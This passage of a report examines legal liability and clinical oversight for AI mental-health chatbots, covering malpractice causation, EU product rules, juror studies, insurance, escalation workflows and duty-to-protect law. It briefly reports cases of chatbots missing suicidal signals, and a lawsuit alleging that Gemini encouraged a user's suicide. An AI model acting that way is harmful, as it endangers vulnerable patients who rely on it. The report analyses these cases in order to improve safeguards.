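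*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called "justified integration", which is not settled law. Clinicians would need to know what a system is for and where it fails, check its output against the patient in front of them, and record their reasons for following or overriding it when suicide risk is involved. The standard works well for a risk score that a psychiatrist reads before discharging someone. It gives less guidance about a conversation the clinician never saw, because the clinician had no output to check and made no decision to record.

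### Would reading the transcript have prevented the injury?

Causation may be the patient's biggest problem. Suppose the psychologist clearly breached the protocol by skipping the weekly sample. The patient must still show that proper sampling would more likely than not have prevented the injury, but a random 10% sample would have had only a 10% chance of including Sunday's conversation.

Earlier warnings would help the patient's case. With *n* worrying conversations, the chance that a 10% sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 41% for five conversations and first exceeds half at seven, when it is 52%. The timing of the review also matters, because a psychologist who reads the sample on Fridays would have seen Sunday's conversation three days too late, even if the sample had included it.

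To prevent the harm, the psychologist would have had to read it in time, recognize the danger and reach the patient, and the patient would have had to accept help. A defense lawyer can raise doubts about each step, although courts don't multiply the probabilities together. Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, which makes the claim easier.

A lighter review duty therefore makes it harder to hold the clinician liable for missing something. Under this protocol, it is often more promising to argue that reviewing 10% was too little, or that the clinic should have screened out high-risk patients. Those decisions belonged to the clinic, and possibly to the psychologist who agreed to them.

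Defendants may also argue that suicide is the patient's own act and breaks the chain of causation. American courts have often accepted this argument from ordinary defendants, but they are less receptive when the defendant's job included preventing self-harm. The fourth element, damage, is easy to prove here because the patient has lasting physical injuries. A patient who suffered only distress would find it harder to win a claim in many American courts.

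### The clinic and its staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This gives the patient a defendant that can pay, but the patient must first establish the employee's fault, as *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out in its analysis of English law. If the psychologist acted reasonably, the vicarious claim fails too.

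Current law treats the chatbot as a product, so the clinic cannot be held liable for its negligence in the way it can for an employed psychologist's. Lawton and colleagues consider a future in which courts treat AI as a member of the clinical team and hold whoever "employs" it responsible. Courts would then have to decide whether to judge the AI against a reasonable AI or a reasonable clinician. A developer that argued for the lower standard would be admitting that its system is worse than a clinician.

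Negligent supervision claims have a similar problem because they developed for people who oversee other people. With a trainee, an expert can describe what a competent trainee would have done and when the supervisor should have stepped in. No such benchmark exists for a chatbot. The patient's lawyer would probably do better to treat the chatbot as equipment and argue that the psychologist monitored it carelessly, like a nurse who doesn't pay enough attention to a heart monitor. The patient then wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot itself was careless.

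Liability also depends on who employs the psychologist. Companies are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, although courts make exceptions when patients reasonably believe the contractor works for the company. Many American telehealth companies arrange for a separate professional corporation to employ their clinicians, partly because some states forbid ordinary companies to practice medicine. A patient who wins against that corporation might find that the technology company holds most of the money.

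A clinic can also be directly negligent, for example by failing to train staff or by hiring too few of them, even if the psychologist is not at fault.

### The developer and the professional in between

In the United States, the patient could sue the developer for a defective design or for failing to warn about the chatbot's limits. The developer may first argue that software is a service or a form of speech, not a product, a question American courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial court about a consumer app with no supervising clinician.

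The psychologist's presence gives the developer another defense. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, who decides whether the drug suits the patient. A chatbot developer could argue that it warned the psychologist that the tool misses indirect references to suicide, and that passing that warning on was the psychologist's job.

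This defense is weaker for the chatbot than for a drug. The doctrine mainly covers failure to warn, so it would not usually excuse a defective design. It also depends on a professional deciding what each patient should use, and the psychologist may never have decided that this patient should use the chatbot. If the psychologist did prescribe it after an assessment and received a clear warning, the developer's defense would be much stronger.

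The developer may argue that the failure to read the transcript, not the chatbot, caused the injury. But someone else's mistake usually doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could foresee it. If the developer knew that clinics read only 10% of conversations, it could foresee that nobody would read most of the chatbot's mistakes. A jury might still divide the blame between the developer, the clinic and the psychologist.

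Mello told Hollowell that holding product developers liable for injuries in health care has historically been difficult, and that clinicians tend to absorb the remaining liability. Some legislators want to make this law. In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues reviewed state bills introduced between January 2022 and May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI in mental health. Only 16 addressed malpractice or liability, and states had enacted one of those.

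State bills would assign liability in different ways. North Carolina's HB 934 would give developers complete immunity and make clinicians liable. Missouri's HB 1462 would hold the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI responsible for harm, which could mean the clinic or the psychologist. Rhode Island's SB 358 would impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, except where the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. That standard would give courts a benchmark for chatbots, which they now lack.

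### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, resolves several of these questions in the patient's favor. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, even if the injury happens later.

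Suppose the clinic is in Germany and the developer first sold the chatbot there in January 2027. The patient has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider the needs of the group the product is intended for. Some users of a mental health chatbot will be suicidal, so the developer would have difficulty arguing that Sunday's message was an unforeseeable use.

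The directive also makes these claims easier to prove. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

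The psychologist's failure to read the transcript does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Under Article 13, a developer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The developer might still recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. Article 13 does allow a reduction for the injured person's own fault, and a developer might argue that a suicide attempt counts as fault. A court should be reluctant to agree when the alleged defect is the tool's failure to recognize suicidal intent.

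Some clinics will count as manufacturers. The definition includes anyone who presents themselves as the maker by putting their name or trademark on a product, so a clinic that offers a purchased chatbot under its own brand risks being treated as its manufacturer. A clinic also runs this risk if it substantially modifies a chatbot without the developer's consent, for example by using a sleep coach to treat depression.

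Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that services generally remain outside the directive, and the psychologist's reading of transcripts is a professional service. National negligence law still applies to it. Madeira and colleagues recount that the European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it did not expect agreement on it. The new rules therefore help patients much more against developers than against clinicians.

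Countries must pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and many are late. Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, lists only three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and reports no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on October 27. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. A patient who sues only the developer might therefore obtain the clinic's review logs.

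Great Britain uses a 1987 act that does not clearly cover stand-alone software. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the final report should follow late that year. Northern Ireland still follows EU product liability law, so the Medical Protection Society expects the new directive to apply there from December 9, 2026. A patient in Belfast could soon find it much easier to bring a claim against a chatbot's developer than a patient in Liverpool would.

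### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Because most malpractice cases settle privately, researchers have studied hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by radiology researcher Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 participants. Participants held the radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Bernstein warned that missing an abnormality AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

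Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were more lenient when the AI had also missed the problem or when they knew the AI's error rate. It also describes a follow-up experiment from March 2026, in which researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of a case. In both, AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, in one version, and both before and after seeing the AI's result in the other.

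Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points either way. Reading twice probably helps, but more than half of the participants still found against the radiologist who did so.

Other experiments have tested how people judge treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 Americans in March 2020 to judge a physician who accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI recommended. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and analyzed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent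 medical experts rather than lay jurors.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the reasonableness of physicians who accepted the advice at an average of 5.45 out of 7, compared with 4.74 for those who rejected it. German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, every group rated physicians about the same whether they accepted or rejected the advice. The AI's support for a nonstandard dose seems to have offset some of the usual risk of departing from standard care.

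None of these experiments involved a mental health chatbot or an unread transcript. In the chatbot case, the AI also missed the problem, as in the version where participants were more lenient. But the radiologist examined the scan and made a mistake, while the psychologist did not read the transcript. Jurors may find that harder to forgive, or they may accept that nobody can read everything. If the chatbot had raised a flag and the psychologist had dismissed it, the radiology results would apply more directly and would count against the psychologist.

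The direction of these results is more useful than the exact percentages. Participants read a short description on their own, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and argue with one another. Tacconelli and colleagues also measured how reasonable a decision seemed, and a fall of 0.7 points on that scale does not correspond to a known number of verdicts.

The results may encourage clinicians to defer to AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology study, told Penn State that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. In mental health care, a psychologist who fears being blamed for dismissing a flag may send the police to the home of someone who was quoting a song. The two-reading result suggests that it could help to have clinicians judge a transcript before they see the AI's risk score. This might be practical for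 flagged conversations, but doing it for every conversation would take far more of the clinician's time.

### Whether clinicians become "liability sinks"

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the people inside.

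Lawton and colleagues call the clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to a Tesla driver whose Autopilot switches off less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver responsible but with no time to act. In health care, claimants sue the clinician because it is cheaper to prove negligence by the last person in the chain than a defect in software. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, argue that health services should plan how to allocate legal responsibility before they adopt AI.

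Some psychiatrists expect to be blamed if they rely on AI and a patient is harmed. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one imagined a psychiatrist who trusted a machine and whose patient then died by suicide, and concluded that "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Others were less sure whether the physician, the institution or the developer would be liable. Fear of being sued can also change how psychiatrists treat patients. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practicing defensively in response to legal pressure.

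The metaphor overstates the financial risk to employed clinicians, because their employer or its insurer usually pays. But payment doesn't remove the finding of fault. American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a clinician's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before granting privileges. Lawton and colleagues also note that clinicians involved in serious incidents can develop depression or post-traumatic stress.

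There is still a good case for naming a professional. An injured patient may not know which companies trained the model, set the alert or stored the transcript. A named psychologist gives the patient someone to question and to report to a licensing board. Madeira and colleagues, who compare liability models, accept that holding clinicians fully responsible "preserves clear human accountability", but they reject this model because it lets developers and institutions avoid the costs of systems they control.

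A named professional can be accountable for harm to a patient without being liable for all of it. Madeira and colleagues distinguish between accountability, which includes explaining and documenting what happened, and liability, which concerns legal remedies. They would hold developers responsible for design and testing, organizations for training, monitoring and escalation, and clinicians for judgments about individual patients. In the chatbot case, the psychologist could explain which conversations they read and why, but only the developer could explain why a goodbye message led to a sleep exercise.

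This division is fairer than making the psychologist responsible for everything, but it could leave the patient worse off if each defendant blames the others. The law could let the patient collect the full amount from any liable party and leave the parties to divide the bill. The EU directive allows this among the businesses it covers. Lawton and colleagues also discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to share the risk through an insurance pool. Either approach would protect the patient better than a long dispute over each party's share of liability.

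### What to check in contracts and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The psychologist should look for one from the clinic that covers legal costs as well as damages and still applies after the psychologist leaves. The clinic should seek one from the developer. An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay, so a start-up's indemnity is more reliable if insurance backs it.

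A contract might also require the psychologist to indemnify the operator for "any claim arising from clinical supervision", which could include the chatbot's mistakes. Malpractice policies often exclude liability that a clinician takes on by contract, so the psychologist might have to pay personally, which is a good reason to refuse the clause.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports the Medical Protection Society's concern that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. Lawton and colleagues add that a developer's contract may stop a clinician who loses a case from seeking a contribution from the developer. The European Union directive forbids contract terms that limit liability to the injured person, but it does not generally stop a developer and a clinic from agreeing that the clinic will ultimately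 bear the cost.

The next check is whether the psychologist's malpractice policy covers supervising software. These policies usually cover "professional services", and an insurer might dispute whether that includes reading a stranger's chatbot transcripts or approving a crisis protocol. A psychologist who helped design the chatbot could also face a claim as a designer, which the policy may not cover. The safest course is to describe the job to the insurer, including the number of users and where they live, and get written confirmation of coverage.

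Some insurers explicitly exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. These are separate from malpractice policies, but a clinic could have one policy that excludes the chatbot and another that covers only the psychologist. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check whether their product, cyber and technology policies cover software and psychological injury.

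Insurance limits matter more for a chatbot than for ordinary therapy, because one fault can harm many people. A common American malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. If a bad update stopped the chatbot from recognizing suicidal messages for a weekend and led to five claims of $1 million each, the supervising psychologist's policy would leave $2 million uncovered. The gap would be larger if the psychologist shared the limit with colleagues or if legal costs counted towards it.

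Many liability insurance policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims brought while the policy is active. A patient may sue years after the psychologist has left the clinic, so someone has to buy extended coverage, known as a tail, and the employment contract should name who pays for it. The contract should also give the psychologist access to the review logs after leaving, because those logs may be the only proof of which transcripts the psychologist was asked to read.

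## Deciding what the clinician reads and when to step in

In the malpractice example, the clinic's review rules made it unlikely that anyone would see Sunday night's conversation in time. A clinic that designs its own workflow has to decide who may use the tool, what a clinician approves or reads, what gets flagged, how quickly someone responds and who can switch the tool off.

There isn't much published practice to copy. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Two services did have monitoring. Staff on the Therabot trial read everything, while the team behind a chatbot called Sona responded to alerts.

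### Therabot: staff read everything

In the Therabot trial, 106 people across the United States with depression, generalized anxiety or an eating disorder used the chatbot, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). A comparison group stayed on a waiting list. The researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

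Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how clinicians and researchers reviewed the chatbot's replies. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* adds that Nicholas Jacobson, who led the trial, personally monitored all the messages. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each over four weeks, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. That comes to about 27,000 messages, not counting the chatbot's replies.

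Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example after it gave medical advice. That is about one intervention per 1,000 participant messages, or about one for every four participants. The safety concerns arose even though the researchers had already screened out people who reported suicidal thoughts.

Staff almost certainly reviewed messages after users had received them. Hepburn describes staff contacting participants to correct replies they had already received, and Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* also reports that clinicians reached out to participants to make the 13 corrections. However, The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a human reviewed every message before it reached the user. Hepburn does not give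 a typical delay between a message's release and its review.

Emergencies got a faster response. When software detected high-risk language, the app displayed a flashing button that linked to 911, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and a crisis text service. A staff member also called or texted the participant.

### Sona: staff answer alerts

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a two-phase test of Sona by company researchers. In April 2026, 624 adults completed a depression questionnaire in the app. One item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and 81 people gave an answer above "not at all". Each of these answers alerted a group of counselors on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Counselors first tried to call after 11 minutes on average but reached only 31% of the 81 people.

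In July the company added text messages and a second kind of alert. A language model read each finished conversation and alerted the counselors if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent danger to others. Of 650 new participants, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 172 triggered an alert within 30 days. Counselors reached 42% of them.

The most serious case shows why a clinic should measure the time it takes to reach a patient as well as the time to the first attempt. One participant triggered an alert at the start of the study and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later the same questionnaire raised another alert, and the participant answered a text and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The counselor asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police met the participant, who denied any intent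 to die and was not taken to hospital.

### Choosing patients and telling them who reads

A clinic can exclude high-risk patients or admit them with closer review. Five of the 21 studies in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Exclusion means fewer emergencies, but it turns away people who may badly need help. Because a patient's risk can rise after the first screening, a clinic that excludes high-risk patients should repeat the screening and still prepare for emergencies.

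The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suggests varying the review by patient risk. Therapists might promptly read entire chat logs for medium- or higher-risk patients, while regular discussions about the tool may be enough for low-risk patients. The office also asks therapists to consider a patient's digital literacy and any history of overreliance on technology before suggesting a chatbot.

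Patients should consent to the monitoring as well as to the chatbot. Under the Utah guidance, the therapist explains how and how often they will monitor conversations, and gets consent again before changing this, for example from reading every conversation to reading 10% of them.

A general notice may not prepare users for contact from a clinician. Sona told participants that a member of the care team might contact them, but several of the seven people interviewed were surprised when someone did, including some who remembered the notice. One suggested putting the warning on its own page at sign-up, separate from the terms of service. A useful notice would be specific: "A psychologist reads one conversation in ten, on weekdays. Nobody reads messages at night."

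### Approving before release or reading afterwards

Approval before release suits prescription renewals, treatment plans and other outputs that can wait a few hours. It is much harder to use in a conversation, because the patient has to wait for a human to approve every reply. It may still be practical in short scheduled sessions. Trained counselors supervised replies in real time for VCounselor, one of the chatbots in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues.

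Software can check replies before release instead. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, compared a generative version of Woebot with a rules-based version in a two-week trial of 160 adults. Filters screened users' messages and the generative version's replies. The researchers recorded four undesirable replies, including one that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. The filters cost little per message, but the trial was too small and short to show how often they would miss something dangerous.

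A clinic could also have a clinician approve a fixed set of crisis messages in advance. One system in the review bypassed ChatGPT when it detected suicidal or self-harm content and sent prewritten replies that pointed to crisis lines. The clinician would review the wording once, but patients may find the replies impersonal.

Reading everything after release can catch problems that no flag was designed to detect, such as the medical advice Therabot gave in its trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that this practice can scale and suggest using software to pick out conversations for human review. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but it can easily miss a single patient in danger. A reasonable compromise is to read everything from new and higher-risk patients, respond to flags from everyone else, and sample the unflagged conversations. The clinic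 could temporarily return to reading everything after a major software update.

### Setting the flag rules

A low threshold catches more people but creates more work and more unwanted calls. Sona's questionnaire item covers passive thoughts of death as well as active suicidal thoughts, and any answer above zero raised an alert. In the second phase, counselors completed 71 follow-up assessments. They found no suicide risk in 30, some risk but no current suicidal thoughts in 40, and current suicidal thoughts in one.

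Glasner and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the app would ask a second set of suicide screening questions and a clinician would immediately contact anyone with current suicidal thoughts. Others would receive safety-planning resources and, where possible, support from their existing therapist. The researchers say this self-administered version would need testing first.

Flags also need to cover indirect language. Hepburn sent several general chatbots a sample message about feeling overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". Character.AI's safety message, which seemed to depend on particular words, did not appear. Sona is instructed to ask directly about safety when several indirect signs occur together, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions. Such a question might have helped the patient in the malpractice example, who mentioned saying goodbye to family.

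Sona's alert system checked each conversation only after it ended, which gave it the full context but could delay an alert during a long exchange. Checking every message would be faster but would probably cause more false alarms.

Clinicians should be alerted to other dangers as well as suicide risk. Therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) thought that suicidal and homicidal content should raise a flag or be off limits to chatbots. A student group therapy pilot, *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026), also flagged mentions of abuse. Its therapists could monitor the chatbot's exchanges and receive alerts about harmful replies, but no such alerts occurred, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the therapists would have responded.

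### Response times, nights and weekends

More urgent flags need shorter deadlines. Legion's "24 business hours" may be fine for a routine question about a prescription, but it is far too slow for someone who has described a suicide plan. A clinic should set one deadline for the first attempt at contact and another for the next step if the patient doesn't answer.

Sona had counselors on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time in the first phase and 24 hours a day on weekdays in the second. It offered the questionnaire only during those hours, which kept most questionnaire alerts within staffed time. Conversations were harder to schedule, and in the second phase 16% of conversation alerts came on weekends, compared with 1.3% of questionnaire alerts.

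Limiting the chatbot to staffed hours would prevent alerts from arriving when no clinician is on duty, but patients would lose out-of-hours access, a major benefit of a chatbot. On-call clinicians can cover nights, although the cost depends on how many alerts the tool produces. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023) also raises the concern that alerts could leave clinicians effectively on duty all the time. A clinic should therefore use a rota rather than send alerts to one psychologist's phone every night.

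The cheapest after-hours option is to refer patients to 988. The line is always open, but the patient has to make the call, and the person who answers does not know them. If nobody at the clinic will see a message until Monday, the chatbot should tell the patient so during the conversation.

### Escalating, stopping and keeping records

Escalation should start with whoever can help soonest without frightening the patient unnecessarily, often the patient's own therapist. Of the people Sona's counselors reached in the second phase, 60% already had mental health support. Glasner and colleagues warn that sending such patients to emergency services may damage trust. But a therapist may not see an urgent message in time, so the workflow also needs a crisis team and, as a last resort, the police.

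The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a pilot of the app in participating Utah school districts. The app offers students emotional support but not therapy, and immediately refers high-risk cases to "trusted adults". Parents must consent, and the company reports regularly to the state on safety and outcomes. An adult at school may know the student and be able to find them within minutes, but may have little training in suicide risk. The description doesn't specify who counts as a trusted adult or who responds during school holidays, so each school should settle both before students start using the app. Each school should also name an alternative contact in case the student is afraid of the first one.

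The chatbot's own behavior in a crisis is a separate decision. Therabot keeps talking, even if the person refuses other help, because Jacobson worries that ending the conversation could make things worse. Clare, another chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, refers the person to crisis services and blocks further use. Blocking prevents a harmful reply but may cut off the patient's only contact. In Sona's first phase, 48 of the 56 people whom counselors never reached talked to the chatbot again. Letting the chatbot keep talking makes sense if clinicians have thoroughly tested its crisis replies; otherwise, prewritten replies are safer.

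A supervising clinician should also be able to stop the tool for everyone without waiting for a manager's approval, for example if alerts fail or a shift has no staff. The Utah guidance recommends that therapists have a backup plan for interruptions and explain it to patients, who may have come to depend on the tool.

Each flag needs a record of who opened it, when, what they read, what they decided and whether they reached the patient. Sona's system kept prompting counselors until they documented the outcome, and all 365 alerts across the two phases have complete records. Clinics also have to decide whether to store full transcripts in patients' health records. They are better evidence, but they expose more private material to colleagues and courts. Storing transcripts separately and logging who opens them limits access while preserving the evidence.

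### The duty to protect other people

A patient may also tell a chatbot that they plan to hurt someone else. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him but let him go, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other reasonable steps.

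Most states now recognize some version of this rule. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that recognize neither. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that some statutes require an imminent danger and others a serious one, and that some apply only if there is an identifiable victim. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) notes that Arizona, Delaware and Illinois impose different duties on different professions. A clinic that works across state lines needs a rule for each state, as it does for the AI restrictions.

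California has since narrowed the *Tarasoff* rule. Under the statute reproduced by FindLaw, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone from a patient's violence only if the patient "has communicated to the psychotherapist" a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

### Do unread messages count?

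Suppose a patient tells the clinic's chatbot on Sunday that they will shoot a named coworker. The supervising psychologist can read the transcript but never opens it, and no alert goes off. It is uncertain whether the psychologist would be liable, because none of the decisions discussed here involved a chatbot.

In California, the psychologist would have a strong defense to a claim by the coworker. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires proof that the patient communicated the threat to the defendant. The coworker's lawyer could argue that a threat in an unread transcript was still communicated, like one in an unopened letter, especially if the clinic had told patients that a psychologist read their messages. But in *Ewing v. Northridge* (2004), a California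 appeals court held that the key question was whether the therapist "actually believed or predicted" a serious risk, and a psychologist who never saw the threat could hardly have done so.

The defense is weaker in states where the legal test is still what a therapist should have determined. There, the coworker could argue that a careful psychologist would have read the transcript. A clinic protocol that required someone to read it would support that argument.

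Once a psychologist has read an alert quoting a patient's threat, they would struggle to argue that nobody had communicated it. In *Ewing v. Goldstein*, where the patient's father had passed on the threat, another California appeals court rejected the view that a threat must come directly from the patient. A court would have to extend this reasoning from a relative to software.

Suicidal messages are probably legally riskier to leave unread than violent ones. California's statute concerns violence against other people, so a claim over a patient's suicide generally depends on ordinary negligence, which takes into account what a careful clinician would have noticed.

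These rules could discourage clinics from reading chatbot conversations. Under the Utah guidance, a therapist's duties to report matters such as child abuse cover those conversations to the extent that the therapist monitors them, so reading more brings more duties. Lior sees a similar incentive for AI companies to avoid monitoring, but expects courts to reject willful blindness when there is clear evidence of serious harm. A clinic that advertised supervision and then avoided reading messages would have an even harder time defending itself.

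### Weighing reading against privacy and candor

Some patients tell a chatbot things they hide from their therapist. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who told a therapist that he was not having suicidal thoughts. Court filings later showed more than 200 mentions of suicide in his conversations with ChatGPT, which his therapist could not access. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, treats such undisclosed conversations as missing clinical evidence.

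But patients may stop confiding in the chatbot if they know a clinician is reading. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of a phone call may have led some participants to underreport suicidal thoughts or avoid the counselors. NCSL reports that some professionals believe duty-to-warn laws similarly discourage people from seeking help or disclosing their intentions. Research on chatbots themselves is mixed. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (2019) reports that people were more open with a computer about mental health symptoms but more reluctant to disclose binge drinking.

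Some Sona participants liked knowing that a human was involved, and one said the call made them respect the app more. These interviews included only seven people, all of whom had triggered an alert and agreed to talk, so they cannot show how many others kept quiet.

Clinicians have the strongest reason to read the messages of higher-risk patients, because they are more likely to find something that changes those patients' care. Reading every message from a patient with mild insomnia intrudes on their privacy for much less benefit. In either case, secret monitoring is a poor way to keep patients candid, because those who discover it may stop trusting both the chatbot and the therapist.

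### How the workflow fails

The most obvious failure is to leave flags unanswered. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. Lior reports the father's claim that Google's system flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that nobody restricted it. Gemini is a general chatbot with no supervising clinician, but a clinic could make the same mistake if it counted alerts sent rather than patients helped.

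Alerts in a shared inbox are more likely to go unanswered, because everyone can assume someone else is responding. Sona's counselors claimed an alert by adding an "eyes" emoji, which prevents two people from calling the same patient but still relies on someone volunteering. A named person on each shift should take any alert that nobody has claimed within a few minutes.

Bulk approval is harder to spot, because every case has a signature. A physician who opens 40 renewals and clicks "approve all" may not have read any of them. The operator can remove that button and record how long each file stays open, although an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it. The operator also has to give reviewers enough time, or they will approve the files one by one without reading them.

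Handovers between the tool and the therapist can fail even when everyone is conscientious. Sona's alert system did not exchange data with outside health records, so a participant's own therapist might never learn about an alert. Jacobson told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that combining a chatbot with human therapy may require as much coordination as two clinicians treating the same patient, and that most therapists won't do it. Limbic Care, a chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, reduces this problem by working within group therapy in Britain's National Health Service, with clinicians supervising it. When the tool and the therapist belong to different organizations, the crisis team should keep responsibility for the patient until the therapist confirms they have taken over.

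Patients may believe someone is monitoring their messages when nobody is. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026) warns that people may use an AI tool as a crisis resource instead of contacting a professional. A label such as "supervised by licensed psychologists" could encourage this. A patient who writes "please tell my therapist I can't do this anymore" late on Saturday may think they have asked for help. The chatbot should tell them whether it has alerted anyone and when that person will respond, and offer to connect them to a crisis line immediately.

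## Calculating how many clinicians the work takes

A promise to read one conversation in ten, or to answer every flag within minutes, commits an operator to a certain number of clinician hours. The operator can estimate those hours before launch:

*Weekly review hours = (conversations × share sampled × minutes per review + flags × minutes per flag) ÷ 60*

Dividing the result by the hours each clinician has free for review gives the number of clinicians. Dividing the number of active users by the number of clinicians gives the supervision ratio.

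It is easy to overstate how many hours clinicians have for review. A full-time clinician also has meetings, training, records and often patients of their own, so a 40-hour week may leave only 25 hours for review. If holidays and sickness keep each clinician away for six weeks a year, a service that needs 14.5 clinicians in an average week has to employ about 16.4.

### A service with 10,000 users

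Suppose an operator has 10,000 active users who hold 30,000 conversations a week, and each clinician has 25 hours a week for review. These inputs and the ones that follow are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with its own measurements.

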